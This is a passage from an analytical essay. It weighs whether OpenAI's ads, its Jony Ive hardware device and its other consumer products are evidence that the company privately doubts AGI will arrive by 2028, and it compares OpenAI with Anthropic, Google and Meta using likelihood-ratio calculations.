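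A company that expected AGI around 2040 would have less reason to spend so far beyond its income in the 2020s, because it could build data centers more slowly and buy better chips later. OpenAI might be spending early because it thinks the next few years will decide who builds AGI. It might also fear losing customers to Anthropic and Google, or expect enough demand for ordinary chatbots and coding tools to use the data centers' capacity. Stan also notes that OpenAI's partners are financing much of the construction, so OpenAI is risking less of its own money than its plans suggest. The spending is modest evidence that OpenAI expects AGI soon, and it at least partly offsets the evidence from the ad forecast.

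A stock market listing could eventually provide better evidence than these presentations. OpenAI announced on June 8, 2026 that it had confidentially submitted a draft Form S-1, the document that a company files with US regulators before it sells shares to the public (Xinhua's *OpenAI confidentially files for potential IPO* (2026)). The draft is still secret, but in a public version OpenAI would be legally liable for misleading statements and would have to describe the main risks to its business. That description could show whether OpenAI considers its own technology a risk to its advertising.

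That version may take a while. Altman said in September that OpenAI would not list its shares in 2026 because of concerns about AI safety. 中财网 reported that some investors gave another reason, management's fear that public markets would not accept a company with such large losses.

The most recent forecast, reported on December 1, puts revenue at $105 billion "by 2027". That would match Altman's offhand answer on the podcast, but EconoTimes' *OpenAI Revenue Projection Reaches $105 Billion by 2027* (2026) describes the figure as unverified and says it is unclear whether it means a year's revenue or a run rate. Either would require growth to accelerate sharply. Dina's *OpenAI revenue gap came from ‘OpenAI’s own investors’* (2026) says Bloomberg reported in October that OpenAI expected a run rate of $70 billion by the end of 2026. At the end of November the rate was about $50 billion, roughly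 the same as two months earlier. Forlini's *OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut* (2026) reports that OpenAI disputes that its growth has stalled and says it is growing rapidly.

Investors are still willing to fund OpenAI, which reportedly raised $11 billion in November at a valuation of $1.25 trillion (Deutscher (2026), in *OpenAI reportedly raises $11B in new funding at $1.25T valuation*). But EconoTimes also mentions investor doubts about its fundraising. If subscriptions and coding tools grow more slowly than OpenAI promised, it will need a large ad forecast even more, however close to AGI its researchers think they are.

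A company with a short timeline was perhaps 90 percent as likely to show investors the ad forecast as a company with a long timeline, a likelihood ratio of 0.9. Multiplying this by the 0.9 for launching the ads would count most of the forecast's evidence twice, because a company that has decided to sell ads will naturally forecast that they grow.

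## OpenAI's hardware device

ChatGPT's ads earned money within weeks of launch. OpenAI has been paying for a hardware device since 2025 and has not started selling it, so the device is a better test of how far ahead the company is planning.

### From the io purchase to the speaker

On May 21, 2025, OpenAI announced that it was buying io, a year-old startup that Jony Ive, Apple's former design chief, had founded with Tang Tan and two others. The deal reportedly valued io at $6.5 billion. OpenAI already owned 23 percent and paid for the rest with $5 billion of its own shares, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI acquires Jony Ive’s io Products in $6.5B all-stock deal* (2025). io had about 55 engineers and designers, according to Fortune's *A little ditty about Jony & Sam* (2025), so the valuation came to almost $120 million for each of them.

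OpenAI has confirmed fairly little about its device. In *A letter from Sam & Jony*, Altman and Ive (2025) wrote that io's staff would join OpenAI, while Ive and his design firm, LoveFrom, would stay independent and do much of OpenAI's design work. They gave no product, price or date. In January 2026 OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, told Axios that the company was on track to unveil its first device in the second half of the year. He did not promise to sell it that year, according to Sina's *OpenAI计划2026年下半年发布首款硬件产品* (2026).

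The rest comes from unnamed sources. OpenAI declined to comment on the product plans that Bloomberg described in August, according to Outlook Business. *OpenAI's first Jony Ive device is a screen-free speaker* (Constantin, July 2026) summarizes an earlier Bloomberg report, which describes a portable speaker with a camera, a battery and no screen. It has parts that move by themselves to make it seem alive. It would control appliances, play music, answer messages and learn about its owner from their emails. In August, Bloomberg added that the speaker was shaped like a doughnut, about the size of a hockey puck, and would cost $300 to $400 (MacRumors, *OpenAI's ChatGPT Speaker Will Be Hockey Puck-Sized and Cost Over $300*, 2026).

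Bloomberg expects OpenAI to start selling the speaker in 2027. However, Yicai's *OpenAI首款AI硬件或于年底启动出货 立讯精密等中国供应商参与* (2026) cited suppliers on November 19 as saying that shipments might begin around the end of 2026, with the Chinese manufacturer Luxshare assembling every unit. Both reports could be right, because products leave the factory before they go on sale. OpenAI had still not announced what the product was. According to Fortune, it originally aimed to have devices by 2026.

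OpenAI released its first hardware device before the speaker, in July 2026. It is a $230 keypad for programmers who use Codex. *OpenAI's first hardware device debuted at $230* (Forlini, 2026) reports finding one on eBay for $1,850. OpenAI made the keypad with a small keyboard company, and an accessory like that doesn't require a long-term plan.

### Apple's lawsuit

On July 10, 2026, Apple sued OpenAI, io, Tan (now OpenAI's chief hardware officer) and Chang Liu, an engineer who had left Apple for OpenAI in January. In its *Complaint for Trade Secret Misappropriation and Breach of Contract* (2026), Apple accused Liu of using a login bug to download dozens of confidential files after he left. It accused Tan of telling job candidates to bring "actual parts" from Apple to their interviews. It also alleged that OpenAI had misled one of Apple's partners into using a secret metal-finishing technique.

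OpenAI denied having or wanting Apple's secrets. It wrote in *Apple is getting this wrong* (2026) that Apple employees had asked Liu to help them find information after he left. The messages it published support this but do not show whether he downloaded the files.

Apple wants damages and an injunction to stop OpenAI from using the disputed information (Washington Examiner's *Apple sues OpenAI over ‘pervasive’ theft of trade secrets*). In October OpenAI agreed not to use the information while the case continues and to have the contents of 14 employees' devices copied as evidence, according to Levytam (2026), in *OpenAI Agrees Not to Use Allegedly Stolen Apple Trade Secrets [Report]*. OpenAI also accused one of its own former employees of taking files about an unreleased product to Apple. Law360's *OpenAI Tells Court Ex-Worker Took Confidential Files To Apple* reported that this might lead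 to counterclaims.

*OpenAI hardware timeline reportedly unchanged after Apple trade secret theft lawsuit* (Mendes, 2026) reports that the lawsuit had not changed OpenAI's schedule by July 13. But in *Sam Altman and Jony Ive formed a dream team to reinvent hardware* (Forlini and Herrera, 2026), law professor Saurabh Vishnubhakat says the suit is more likely to slow the speaker project than to end it. OpenAI might have to redo engineering work or replace a supplier. If the company expects AGI at the end of 2028, a year's delay would cut the time it has to sell speakers before then by about half.

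### Why the device is a better test than the ads

OpenAI already had the app and the users when it began selling ads, but it has to design a speaker, find suppliers, equip a factory and build up stock before it can sell one. The speaker is meant to be the first of several devices. Reuters' *OpenAI developing AI devices including smart speaker, The Information reports* (2026) mentions a possible lamp and glasses, and puts mass production of the glasses no earlier than 2028. Hardware companies often improve a product over several generations before it sells well, so OpenAI may not expect the first speaker to make much money.

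OpenAI has not published a sales forecast, but a rough calculation gives some idea of the payback time. If it makes $100 on each speaker after manufacturing and shipping, it would have to sell 50 million to earn back the $5 billion it paid for io. If it sold 5 million in 2027, 10 million in 2028, 15 million in 2029 and 20 million in 2030, it would reach that total at the end of 2030. Salaries, factory equipment and marketing would push the date into 2031 or later.

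| Date | Hardware | Distance from AGI at the end of 2028 |
|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | OpenAI announces the io purchase | about 3½ years before |
| 2027 | The speaker goes on sale, if the reports are right | 1 to 2 years before |
| 2028 | Mass production of the glasses could begin | less than a year before |
| End of 2030 | Speaker sales repay the purchase, in the example | 2 years after |

That sales estimate is generous for a company that has never made a consumer device. The Humane AI Pin, a voice assistant that clipped onto a shirt, failed commercially after its makers raised $241 million.

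The speaker could also lead people to subscribe to ChatGPT. If a fifth of buyers took out a $20-a-month plan they would not otherwise have bought, the subscriptions would bring in at most about $1 billion by the end of 2028. Together with $1.5 billion from speaker sales, that is only half of what OpenAI paid for io.

The purchase looks stranger now that the schedule has slipped. In May 2025 OpenAI hoped to have devices by 2026, which would have allowed at least two years of sales before the end of 2028. But even if sales in the same example started a year earlier, the purchase would not pay for itself until the end of 2029.

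It is less obvious that AGI would make a speaker worthless than that it would make an ad business worthless, though critics usually assume that it would do so to any gadget. Ads need people who still shop around for products, whereas people could use a speaker to talk to the AGI. Altman's "personal AGI" would presumably need a device, and a better model would make the speaker more useful. But an AI that outperformed human engineers could design a better speaker, and OpenAI's rivals might have such an AI soon after OpenAI did. In that case, a speaker that people designed in 2025 would not give OpenAI much of a lead in 2030.

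OpenAI's decision to buy io is stronger evidence of a long timeline than its decision to continue the speaker project. It kept the project in March 2026, when it dropped Sora and Instant Checkout, but that could have made sense even if its leaders had come to expect AGI sooner. Canceling the speaker wouldn't recover the $5 billion in shares OpenAI paid for io, so it had to consider only the remaining costs, which sales of 15 million speakers by the end of 2028 could easily cover. Designing a speaker also takes few of the chips that were in short supply.

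### Paying in shares

OpenAI paid for io in shares, so the purchase took almost no cash away from research. But OpenAI could instead have sold $5 billion of new shares to investors and spent the money on compute. At $2 an hour per GPU, $5 billion would rent about 285,000 GPUs for a year.

Shares are also an expensive way to pay if a company thinks it is about to build AGI. Its leaders would expect the shares to become far more valuable than investors realized, so they would rather borrow the money and keep the shares. Investors valued OpenAI at $300 billion around the time of the purchase (Kopytoff, Kahn and Oreskovic, 2025, *OpenAI's hiring of legendary former Apple design boss Jony Ive*), so $5 billion was about 1.7 percent of the company. The same percentage of the $1.25 trillion valuation reported in November 2026 is about $21 billion. However, OpenAI has issued many more shares since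 the purchase, so io's former owners now have a smaller percentage.

OpenAI pays for many things in shares, including, indirectly, much of its computing power, which it funds by selling shares to investors. It may also have had no cheaper way to get Ive. Paying in shares is therefore weak evidence that OpenAI expects AGI to be far off, but it does not justify the purchase either.

### A team across town

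The claim that the device takes few people away from AGI research holds up better. io's staff added only about 1 percent to OpenAI's headcount of roughly 5,000. In February 2026, Reuters relayed a figure of more than 200 people working on devices, and by July Forlini and Herrera put the hardware team at more than 400. The team works in io's old building, across San Francisco from OpenAI's headquarters. Apple claims in its complaint that more than 400 of its former employees now work at OpenAI. People who used to design phones and watches would not otherwise be training language models.

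Some researchers are probably working on the speaker, because it has to understand speech in a noisy kitchen, interpret images from its camera and answer quickly. But OpenAI already works on voice for ChatGPT, and an AGI that can deal with people would need many of the same abilities. The speaker will also use more chips once people own it, especially if it listens and watches for much of the day.

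The time the device takes from executives is harder to dismiss. Altman and Ive often visit each other's offices, and Tan now has a lawsuit to deal with while he sets up manufacturing. Altman is also trying to raise money, build data centers and prepare a stock market listing. An executive who expected AGI in 2028 might have had better uses for the time, though nobody outside the company knows how many hours the device takes.

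### Reaching users without Apple or Google

A company that expects AGI might want a way to deliver it that no rival controls. Most people use ChatGPT on phones that run Apple's or Google's software. Both companies have their own AI assistants, and they could limit what ChatGPT does on a phone or make their assistants easier to reach. Anshel Sag, an analyst at Moor Insights & Strategy, told Forlini and Herrera that OpenAI was "being forced to build hardware" to get more control. According to a Fortune headline, former Apple executive Tony Fadell has argued that Apple will never give OpenAI the real-world data that ChatGPT needs.

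This is a good reason to build a device, but not a very good reason to build a speaker by 2028. Even if OpenAI sold 15 million speakers by then, they would reach only a little over 1 percent of ChatGPT's more than a billion weekly users. Apple and Google would still control access to nearly all the others when AGI arrived. A speaker also cannot open the apps on its owner's phone unless Apple or Google allows it. An OpenAI phone would solve more of the problem but take even longer to develop. The analyst Ming-Chi Kuo has reported that the company may be considering one.

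Forlini and Herrera give a more conventional explanation, which is that OpenAI no longer has a clear lead in language models and a device would keep people using its models even if they were no better than anyone else's. This fits Altman's view that AGI will become cheap and ordinary, but not an expectation that OpenAI will pull far ahead of its rivals within three years, because people would seek out a much better model even if they didn't own OpenAI's speaker.

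### The device as a hedge

OpenAI's best defense is that its leaders could think AGI was likely by 2028 and still prepare for being wrong. Buying io was a fairly small bet, at 1.7 percent of the company, and the reward could be enormous. Apple was worth more than $3 trillion when OpenAI announced the purchase, largely because of the iPhone.

The more confident OpenAI's leaders were that AGI would arrive soon, the more a hit device would have to be worth to justify the $5 billion bet. Suppose the device is worthless if AGI arrives by the end of 2028, and otherwise has a one-in-ten chance of becoming a hit. The bet breaks even when the chance of no AGI by then, times one tenth, times the value of a hit, equals $5 billion. If the leaders put the chance of AGI at 60 percent, a hit would have to be worth $125 billion. At 90 percent it would have to be worth $500 billion, or about a sixth of Apple's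 value, and at 99 percent it would have to be worth $5 trillion, which is more than Apple.

So the purchase is good evidence that OpenAI was not nearly certain AGI would arrive by 2028, but OpenAI could still have thought it more likely than not. Few people at OpenAI claimed near-certainty in public. In a Bloomberg Businessweek interview in January 2025, four months before the purchase, Altman said that AGI would probably arrive during the presidential term that ends in January 2029. That "probably" and his later caveat about the March 2028 goal for an automated researcher are both consistent with the purchase being a hedge in case AGI took longer.

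Still, OpenAI had other protection against a late AGI. It already had subscriptions and business customers, and it was considering ads, which would earn money much sooner than the device. If OpenAI had wanted only a hedge, it might have stopped there. The hardware team has also grown to at least seven times its size when OpenAI bought io, which makes hardware look more like a business that OpenAI means to build than a hedge.

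### How much the device counts

The device probably won't repay its cost before 2030, which supports the critics' view that OpenAI doesn't expect AGI soon. The support is weak, because the device diverts few researchers and a company with a short timeline could still want it as a hedge. A company with a short timeline was perhaps 70 percent as likely to buy io as one with a long timeline, a likelihood ratio of 0.7. This makes the purchase stronger evidence of a long timeline than the Atlas browser or the ads.

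Three figures that OpenAI has not released could change this estimate, the first of which is the budget. At $500,000 a year each, 400 employees cost $200 million a year, which OpenAI can easily afford. If it has also committed several billion dollars to factories and components for products due after 2028, the ratio should be closer to 0.5.

Who works on the device matters more than how many people do. Another 400 mechanical engineers would barely change the estimate, but having 50 of OpenAI's best researchers work full time on the speaker would sacrifice real progress toward AGI.

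Internal sales targets would be the most useful of the three. If OpenAI planned in 2025 to sell 50 million devices by the end of 2028, it expected to earn back the purchase price before AGI arrived, so the ratio should be close to one even if the target was unrealistic. If its plan showed losses until 2032, the critics would have much better evidence than they have now.

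## OpenAI compared with Anthropic, Google and Meta

If ads and consumer products suggest that a lab doesn't expect AGI soon, the labs with the shortest timelines should have the fewest such products. Comparing OpenAI with its rivals is a rough way to check this, because they work with similar technology and their leaders have given different dates for AGI.

At the start of 2026 OpenAI's timeline was among the shortest. Axios noted in a January report on Hassabis that his peers at Anthropic and OpenAI thought AGI could arrive as early as 2026 or 2027. "As early as" is a weak commitment, since someone who sees a 10 percent chance of AGI in 2027 can honestly say it. OpenAI's later statements suggested slightly later dates. Brockman told Kantrowitz in the spring that he expected AGI within the next couple of years, and in September OpenAI kept March 2028 as its date for a fully automated researcher.

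### Anthropic

Anthropic said in 2025 that it expected powerful AI in late 2026 or early 2027, a period that has now begun. It publicly filed to sell shares on October 26. Franzen (2026), in *Anthropic files to go public on NASDAQ as $ANT*, reports that Anthropic wants Claude to become millions of autonomous collaborators that handle assignments lasting weeks. Anthropic had listed working on a task for weeks among the abilities of powerful AI, so it had probably not met its own standard by October, although the goal may have more to do with the number of agents than with how long each can work.

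The filing shows revenue of $16.3 billion for the first half of 2026, 14 times as much as a year earlier. Most of Anthropic's revenue comes from businesses. In November 2025 Smith said that corporate customers accounted for about 80 percent of it, and that Anthropic was trying to avoid image and video generation because they need so much computing power. Anthropic therefore had no video product like Sora to shut down when chips ran short.

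Anthropic set out its public position on ads in *Claude is a space to think*, published in February 2026, the month OpenAI began testing ads. It promised that users would see no sponsored links beside their conversations with Claude, and that advertisers would not influence Claude's answers. If someone mentioned trouble sleeping, it argued, an assistant without ads would look into stress, habits and the bedroom, while one that depends on ads would also have a reason to look for something to sell. Anthropic also argued that even ads kept separate from the answers would reward a company for keeping people in the app longer, and that such incentives tend to grow once a company builds revenue targets around them.

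Anthropic's promise to keep Claude free of ads still holds. *Which AI Chatbots Show Ads?* (Zoltan, 2026) lists Claude as ad-free, based on a check of the companies' own pages on December 6. Anthropic did not rule out ads permanently, though. It said only that it would be open about its reasons if it had to reconsider.

None of Anthropic's reasons for the pledge involves AGI. As with Altman's worry at Harvard, harm that builds up slowly matters most to a company that expects to run an assistant for many years, so the pledge fits a long AGI timeline at least as well as a short one.

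Anthropic also said in the same statement that it was particularly interested in having Claude handle a purchase or booking from start to finish, which is roughly what OpenAI's Wallet is for. It has no problem with users starting the transaction but objects to advertisers doing so.

### Google

In January Hassabis told Axios that AGI was 5 to 10 years away, that Google had "no plans" for ads in Gemini, and that he felt no pressure to make "knee-jerk decisions" about them. He distinguished Gemini from Google's search engine, where ads were already appearing alongside AI answers. He argued that people who search usually have a clear purpose, whereas an assistant is supposed to work on its user's behalf. He also said his team would watch how people reacted to the ads in ChatGPT.

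Between January and October his timeline shortened by roughly four years, though he was still using his demanding definition of AGI. By May he broadly expected AGI around 2030 and thought 2029 was possible, according to Axios' *DeepMind CEO*. In October The Free Press Journal reported that he expected it within two to three years and was "updating nearer and nearer". The midpoint of his range had moved from about mid-2033 to about the spring of 2029.

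Google expanded its ads over the same months, starting with search. In late October it extended ads in AI Mode, the conversational version of its search engine, to 10 more countries, including India, Australia and Canada, and introduced ads on follow-up questions in the United States (Sood, 2026, *Google AI Mode is getting more ads*). Google had also changed its privacy policy so that information from a user's connected Gmail, Photos and Drive could shape these ads (Osmundson, 2026, *Google Privacy Update Lets Connected Apps Shape AI Mode Ads*). An ad that responds to several turns of conversation and draws on the user's email is very close to an ad in an assistant, so the distinction Hassabis drew in January now means less in practice.

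The Gemini app still has no ads, but Google is working on them. In early December The Bureau of Investigative Journalism, a nonprofit newsroom, reported on a Google DeepMind job listing for an engineering director who would build ads into the app. *Google planea anuncios en Gemini con datos de chats* (Dergarabedian, 2026) describes the work as recognizing from several turns of a conversation that a user might want to buy something, and matching that user with a paid product. When the Bureau asked about the listing, Google changed the job title to director of app monetization but did not change the duties. Google has not set a launch date, according to *Google Gemini, in arrivo la pubblicità basata sulle conversazioni* (Dosi, 2026).

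In January, Hassabis treated ads as a sign that a lab did not expect AGI soon. By December, he expected AGI about four years earlier than he had before, yet his own lab was hiring someone to put ads in its assistant. If ads really were such a sign, Google should have been moving away from them.

Google's finances explain its behavior better than its AGI forecasts do. In *Google AI Mode gains local retailer ads after Search growth slows*, Rijo (2026) reports that Search growth had slowed to 12 percent and that Google had said AI Mode earns less. Rijo also found four paid placements in a single AI Mode answer. Battelle wrote that shares of Alphabet, Google's parent company, fell more than 12 percent on October 29, wiping out nearly half a trillion dollars. Investors were worried that people were moving from ordinary search to AI answers. A company in that position would want ads in its assistant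 whatever its chief AI scientist thought about AGI by 2029.

Google's change also shows that a company commits itself to little when it says it has no plans for ads. Google was hiring for ads within 11 months of Hassabis's statement. Friar said much the same about OpenAI in December 2024, and OpenAI was testing ads 14 months later.

### Meta and xAI

Meta earns nearly all its money from ads and says it is trying to build superintelligence. Its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, wrote in July 2025 that superintelligence was in sight, but he gave no date, so it is harder to tell when Meta expects AGI than when the other labs do.

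Two months later, Meta launched its Vibes video feed. It also uses conversations with its assistant, Meta AI, to choose the ads people see on Facebook and Instagram. The chats contain no ads. Zoltan reports that Meta uses both typed and spoken chats, except those on topics it lists as sensitive, and that users have no setting to turn this off. Meta does not use chats to choose ads in the EU, the UK or South Korea.

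These decisions are very weak evidence about when Meta expects AGI. The company already had the feeds, the advertisers and the software that matches ads to people, so using chats to target ads was a small step. A video feed was also a much more ordinary product for Meta than for OpenAI, which had never run a social network.

Elon Musk's company xAI promised advertisers paid placement in its chatbot, Grok, in August 2025. Zoltan found no sign that xAI had launched this by December 2026. Announcing a product without launching it takes almost no money or effort, so the promise is poor evidence of what xAI expects.

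### How well the argument fits

| Lab | Timeline in early 2026 | Timeline in late 2026 | Main revenue | Ads and consumer apps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | AGI as early as 2026 or 2027 | Its forecast period for powerful AI has begun | Businesses and developers | No ads in Claude |
| OpenAI | AGI as early as 2026 or 2027 | Automated researcher by March 2028 | Subscriptions and businesses | Ads in ChatGPT; launched and closed Sora and Atlas; device in development |
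| Google | 5 to 10 years | 2 to 3 years | Ads | No ads in Gemini yet, but hiring for them; ads in AI search |
| Meta | Superintelligence "in sight", no date | No clear date | Ads | Chats shape ads elsewhere; Vibes video feed |

Anthropic fits the critics' argument well, because it has a very short timeline and no ads. OpenAI doesn't fit, because its stated timeline is nearly as short and it sells ads. Google's Gemini assistant didn't fit in January 2026 either. It had no ads, although Hassabis had a much longer timeline than his rivals and so, by the critics' reasoning, less reason to avoid them.

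Google's decision about whether to put ads in Gemini is a fairer comparison than its whole ad business, because its leaders faced that decision in 2026. The company as a whole fits the pattern of longer timelines going with more advertising, since it had the longest stated timeline of the three that gave dates and has the largest ad business in the world. But Google started selling search ads in 2000, ten years before DeepMind existed, so that business isn't evidence of what Google's leaders believed about AGI in 2026.

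The critics have a better reply about OpenAI, which is that the comparison takes each lab's stated timeline at face value, while they argue that OpenAI's statements are insincere. If Altman privately thinks AGI is 15 years away, OpenAI has a long timeline and sells ads, as their argument predicts. This reply is consistent but circular, because it uses the ads to establish that OpenAI's timeline is long and then uses the long timeline to explain the ads.

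Google's case in January is harder to dismiss this way. Hassabis would have to have been hiding a short timeline, which he had no obvious reason to do, and he was willing to announce a shorter one later in the year.

### What else could produce the pattern

Three differences between the companies could explain their positions on ads without reference to AGI. The most obvious is the cost of serving people who don't pay. ChatGPT has at least 900 million such users, but cost can't be the whole explanation, because the Gemini app has a similar problem and still shows no ads. The app passed 1 billion monthly users in October, up from about 650 million a year earlier, according to *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn* (Rijo, 2026).

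Google could afford to wait to put ads in Gemini because it had other income. On Cyber Monday, ChatGPT's ads earned money at a rate of about $3.30 a year per non-paying user. At that rate, showing ads to all of Gemini's users would bring in $3.3 billion a year, adding less than 1 percent to Alphabet's annual revenue of more than $350 billion. The same ads would matter much more to OpenAI, which has no older business to fund it.

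However, an existing ad business also makes it easier to start. Google already has the salespeople, advertisers and auction software that OpenAI had to recruit or build. Google's ad business can therefore explain both why it waited in January and why it was hiring in December, so it is a weak explanation by itself. It is more useful alongside the trend in search. While search was growing quickly, Google had little reason to risk annoying Gemini's users, but it had more reason once growth slowed.

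Waiting also made sense for Google because OpenAI was about to find out, at its own expense, how people would react to ads in an assistant. By December Google had ten months of OpenAI's results to learn from.

Anthropic's type of customer is probably the main reason it doesn't run ads. Suppose Claude had 90 million non-paying users, an invented figure that is about a tenth of ChatGPT's. At ChatGPT's Cyber Monday pace per user, ads would bring in about $300 million a year. That would add about 0.9 percent to Anthropic's revenue, which was running at $32.6 billion a year in the first half of 2026. Even with three times as many users, ads would add less than 3 percent.

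For that small gain, Anthropic would risk upsetting the customers who supply most of its revenue. A bank that uses Claude to read confidential contracts would not want Anthropic to sell ads, even if they appeared only in the free version. Axios quotes Hassabis as saying that business customers were pushing AI companies for stronger guarantees about security and the handling of sensitive data.

Anthropic therefore gave up very little by promising not to sell ads, and it could use the promise to set Claude apart from ChatGPT. This makes the promise weak evidence of what the company believes about AGI.

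It would mean more if Anthropic badly needed the money. According to Smith, Anthropic expected in late 2025 to burn cash equal to about a third of its revenue in 2026 and 9 percent in 2027, whereas OpenAI expected to burn 57 percent in both years. But Anthropic still needs money. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue*, reports a net loss of $80.7 billion. That figure does not measure the cash Anthropic spent, and Franzen cautions that it needs explaining.

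### Why four companies cannot separate these causes

Anthropic expects AGI soon, has business customers, has no older ad business and presumably has far fewer free users than ChatGPT. Any of these could explain why Claude has no ads. Telling these explanations apart would require a company that shares only some of these features. For example, no existing lab expects AGI soon and also has a billion free users and plenty of income from something other than ads. If such a lab existed and also refused to sell ads, the critics would have a much stronger case.

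The closest thing to a controlled comparison is between OpenAI and Anthropic. Both are AI startups that need outside investment, and both said in early 2026 that AGI might be very near, yet OpenAI sells ads, which Anthropic has promised not to do. If their stated timelines are sincere, the small difference between them can hardly explain such different decisions, and differences in the companies' customers and free users are more likely causes. But the timelines may not be sincere, and the comparison involves only two companies.

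The real pattern across the four labs is mixed, but even the perfect match between short timelines and no ads that the critics want would be weak evidence. Suppose two labs put ads in their assistants and two do not, and that timelines have no effect on the decision. There are six ways to choose the two labs without ads, so they would be the two with the shortest timelines by chance one time in six.

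A lab's timeline may also influence which customers it seeks. Anthropic might have concentrated on programmers because it expected AI to start speeding up AI research soon and wanted to be good at the work that research requires. In that case, its short timeline would be part of the reason it has business customers and therefore no ads. Comparing only labs with similar customers would then remove a real effect of the timeline along with misleading differences between labs.

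A lab's business could also influence the timeline it states publicly. A startup that sells AI agents to businesses and has to keep raising money benefits from saying that its agents will soon do the work of skilled employees. Hassabis's lab belongs to a very profitable company and has less need to impress investors, which might help explain why his public estimate was longer in January. Since a lab's business could affect its decision about ads too, stated timelines and ad decisions might be related even if leaders' private beliefs had no effect on either.

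Adding more chatbots to the comparison doesn't solve the problem, though Perplexity is a useful case. Microsoft's Copilot and Amazon's shopping assistant show ads, according to Zoltan, and both companies already had ad businesses. Perplexity, a startup whose main product is an AI search engine, phased out its ads in late 2025. It is not one of the labs racing to build AGI, so a belief that AGI is near is unlikely to explain its decision.

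## How far the cases should move an estimate

Four labs are too few to show how expecting AGI soon affects what a company sells, so an estimate has to be based on judgments about each of OpenAI's products. The table lists the strongest evidence of a long timeline first. The likelihood ratios are rough judgments, and readers can replace any they disagree with.

| Product | When it pays back | What it diverts | Why a company with a short timeline might do it anyway | Likelihood ratio |
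|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware device | Probably after 2030 | Executives' time, few researchers | A hedge, and a way around Apple and Google | 0.7 |
| Atlas browser | Slowly, through subscriptions or later ads | Some engineers who could build agents | Practice for agents that use websites | 0.8 |
| Sora app | It never did | Scarce chips | Research on video models | 0.85 |
| Ads in ChatGPT | Within months | Some engineers, few chips | Income to spend on compute | 0.9 |
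| Ad forecast to 2030 | Mostly in 2029 and 2030 | Almost nothing | Raising money now | 0.9 |
| Instant Checkout | At once, if people use it | Almost nothing | A commission on each sale | About 1 |

The device should move an estimate more than Sora, which Newport wrote about, or ads, which Hassabis wrote about, because the device will take so long to pay back. The ad forecast extends just as far into the future, but it is weaker evidence because OpenAI gave up almost nothing by showing it to investors.

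Sora is the hardest case to judge because, although it used scarce chips, many companies with the same video model would also have launched an app. The 0.85 covers only the launch, and the closure, at about 1.1, partly offsets it.

### An illustrative calculation

Suppose an observer initially gives even odds that a lab expects AGI by the end of 2028, then learns that the lab sells ads. The numbers in this example are invented, and they support the critics' case more strongly than the table does.

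1. A lab that expects AGI by then would sell ads with probability 0.6. A lab that doesn't would sell them with probability 0.8.
2. The likelihood ratio is 0.6 divided by 0.8, or 0.75.
3. Even odds are 1 to 1. Multiplying by the ratio makes them 0.75 to 1.
4. As a probability, that is 0.75 divided by 1.75, so the estimate falls from 50% to 43%.

A consumer device moves the estimate further. If the probability that a lab would develop one is 0.3 when it expects AGI soon and 0.6 when it doesn't, the ratio is 0.5, and the device alone lowers the estimated probability that the lab expects AGI soon from 50% to 33%.

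The result also depends on where the observer starts:

| Likelihood ratio | Starting at 20% | Starting at 50% | Starting at 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 (ads, from the ranking) | 18% | 47% | 78% |
| 0.75 (ads, in the example) | 16% | 43% | 75% |
| 0.7 (device, from the ranking) | 15% | 41% | 74% |
| 0.5 (device, in the example) | 11% | 33% | 67% |

Someone who was fairly sure that OpenAI expected AGI soon should still think so after seeing the ads. The ads would lower an estimate from 50% to 10% only if the likelihood ratio were about 0.11. If 80% of labs with longer timelines would sell ads, that ratio means only about one in eleven labs with short timelines would. The joke that Kantrowitz repeated to Hassabis implies something like this, which is hard to believe when the companies lose billions of dollars a quarter.

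One reason to think even a ratio of 0.75 is too low for ads is that "doesn't expect AGI by 2028" includes labs that expect it in 2031. Such a lab has less use for an ad business than one that expects AGI in 2045. If half of the labs with later dates were of this kind and would sell ads with probability 0.7, the group's average probability would drop from 0.8 to 0.75. The ratio would rise to 0.8 and the estimate would end at 44%.

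The other reason is that a lab can expect AGI soon without expecting it to change much at first. eWeek's *OpenAI’s Reset* reports that Altman told TIME he expected OpenAI to have, by the end of 2026, an internal system it would call AGI. But in a 2025 blog post quoted in VentureBeat's *Decoding OpenAI's Super Bowl ad and Sam Altman's grandiose blog post*, he wrote that "life will go on mostly the same in the short run". Someone who believes both would be about as likely to sell ads as anyone else, so the 0.6 should be nearly 0.8 and the ratio close to one.

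### Counting one strategy twice

Multiplying the example's ratios for ads and the device gives 0.375, which lowers the estimate from 50% to 27%. That overstates the shift, because it treats the ads and the device as unrelated decisions. Altman told Thompson in March 2025 that he wanted several products as big as ChatGPT. Once an observer knows that OpenAI chose to become a large consumer company, one more consumer product is not very surprising.

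Suppose, at the other extreme, that every lab that builds a device also sells ads. The chance of seeing both is then the chance of seeing the device, which is 0.3 for a lab with a short timeline and 0.6 for any other. The ratio for the pair is 0.5, so adding the ads leaves the estimate at 33%. If the link between the two decisions is about equally strong in both kinds of lab, the estimate should fall between 27% and 33%.

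The ratios in the ranking have the same problem. Multiplying those for the device, Atlas, Sora and the ads gives 0.43, which would lower a 50% estimate to 30%. Using only the device, as if the other products followed automatically from the same strategy, gives 41%. The true figure is probably nearer 41%, since OpenAI launched or announced all of these within about nine months of each other, under the same leaders. Both figures leave out OpenAI's plans to spend far more on data centers than it earns, which are modest evidence that it expects AGI soon and would push the estimate back up.

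### From the lab's belief to the world

All of these percentages concern what a lab expects. The products are much weaker evidence about when AGI will arrive.

Suppose the probability of AGI by the end of 2028 is 40% if the lab expects it and 20% if the lab doesn't. Before learning about the ads, the observer thinks the two cases are equally likely, so the overall probability is 30%. Afterwards the observer puts the probability that the lab expects AGI by then at 43%, and the overall probability falls to 28.6%. A seven-point fall in the estimate of what the lab believes therefore lowers the estimate of what will happen by 1.4 points.

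The shrinkage depends on the gap between 40% and 20%, which reflects how much the lab knows that outsiders don't. Because the gap is 20 points, only a fifth of any change in the probability that the lab expects AGI by 2028 carries over to the probability of AGI by then. Even a leaked memo proving that nobody at the lab expected it by 2028 would lower the overall probability only from 30% to 20%. Someone who trusts labs far more, and puts the two figures at 70% and 10%, would go from 40% to about 36% on learning about the ads. Someone who thinks labs forecast no better than anyone else should not change their estimate.

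OpenAI met its September 2026 goal for an AI research intern, which supports a larger gap. Altman's prediction to TIME will provide another check at the end of 2026, only weeks away, but a poor one because OpenAI decides for itself what to call AGI.

### Different timelines inside one company

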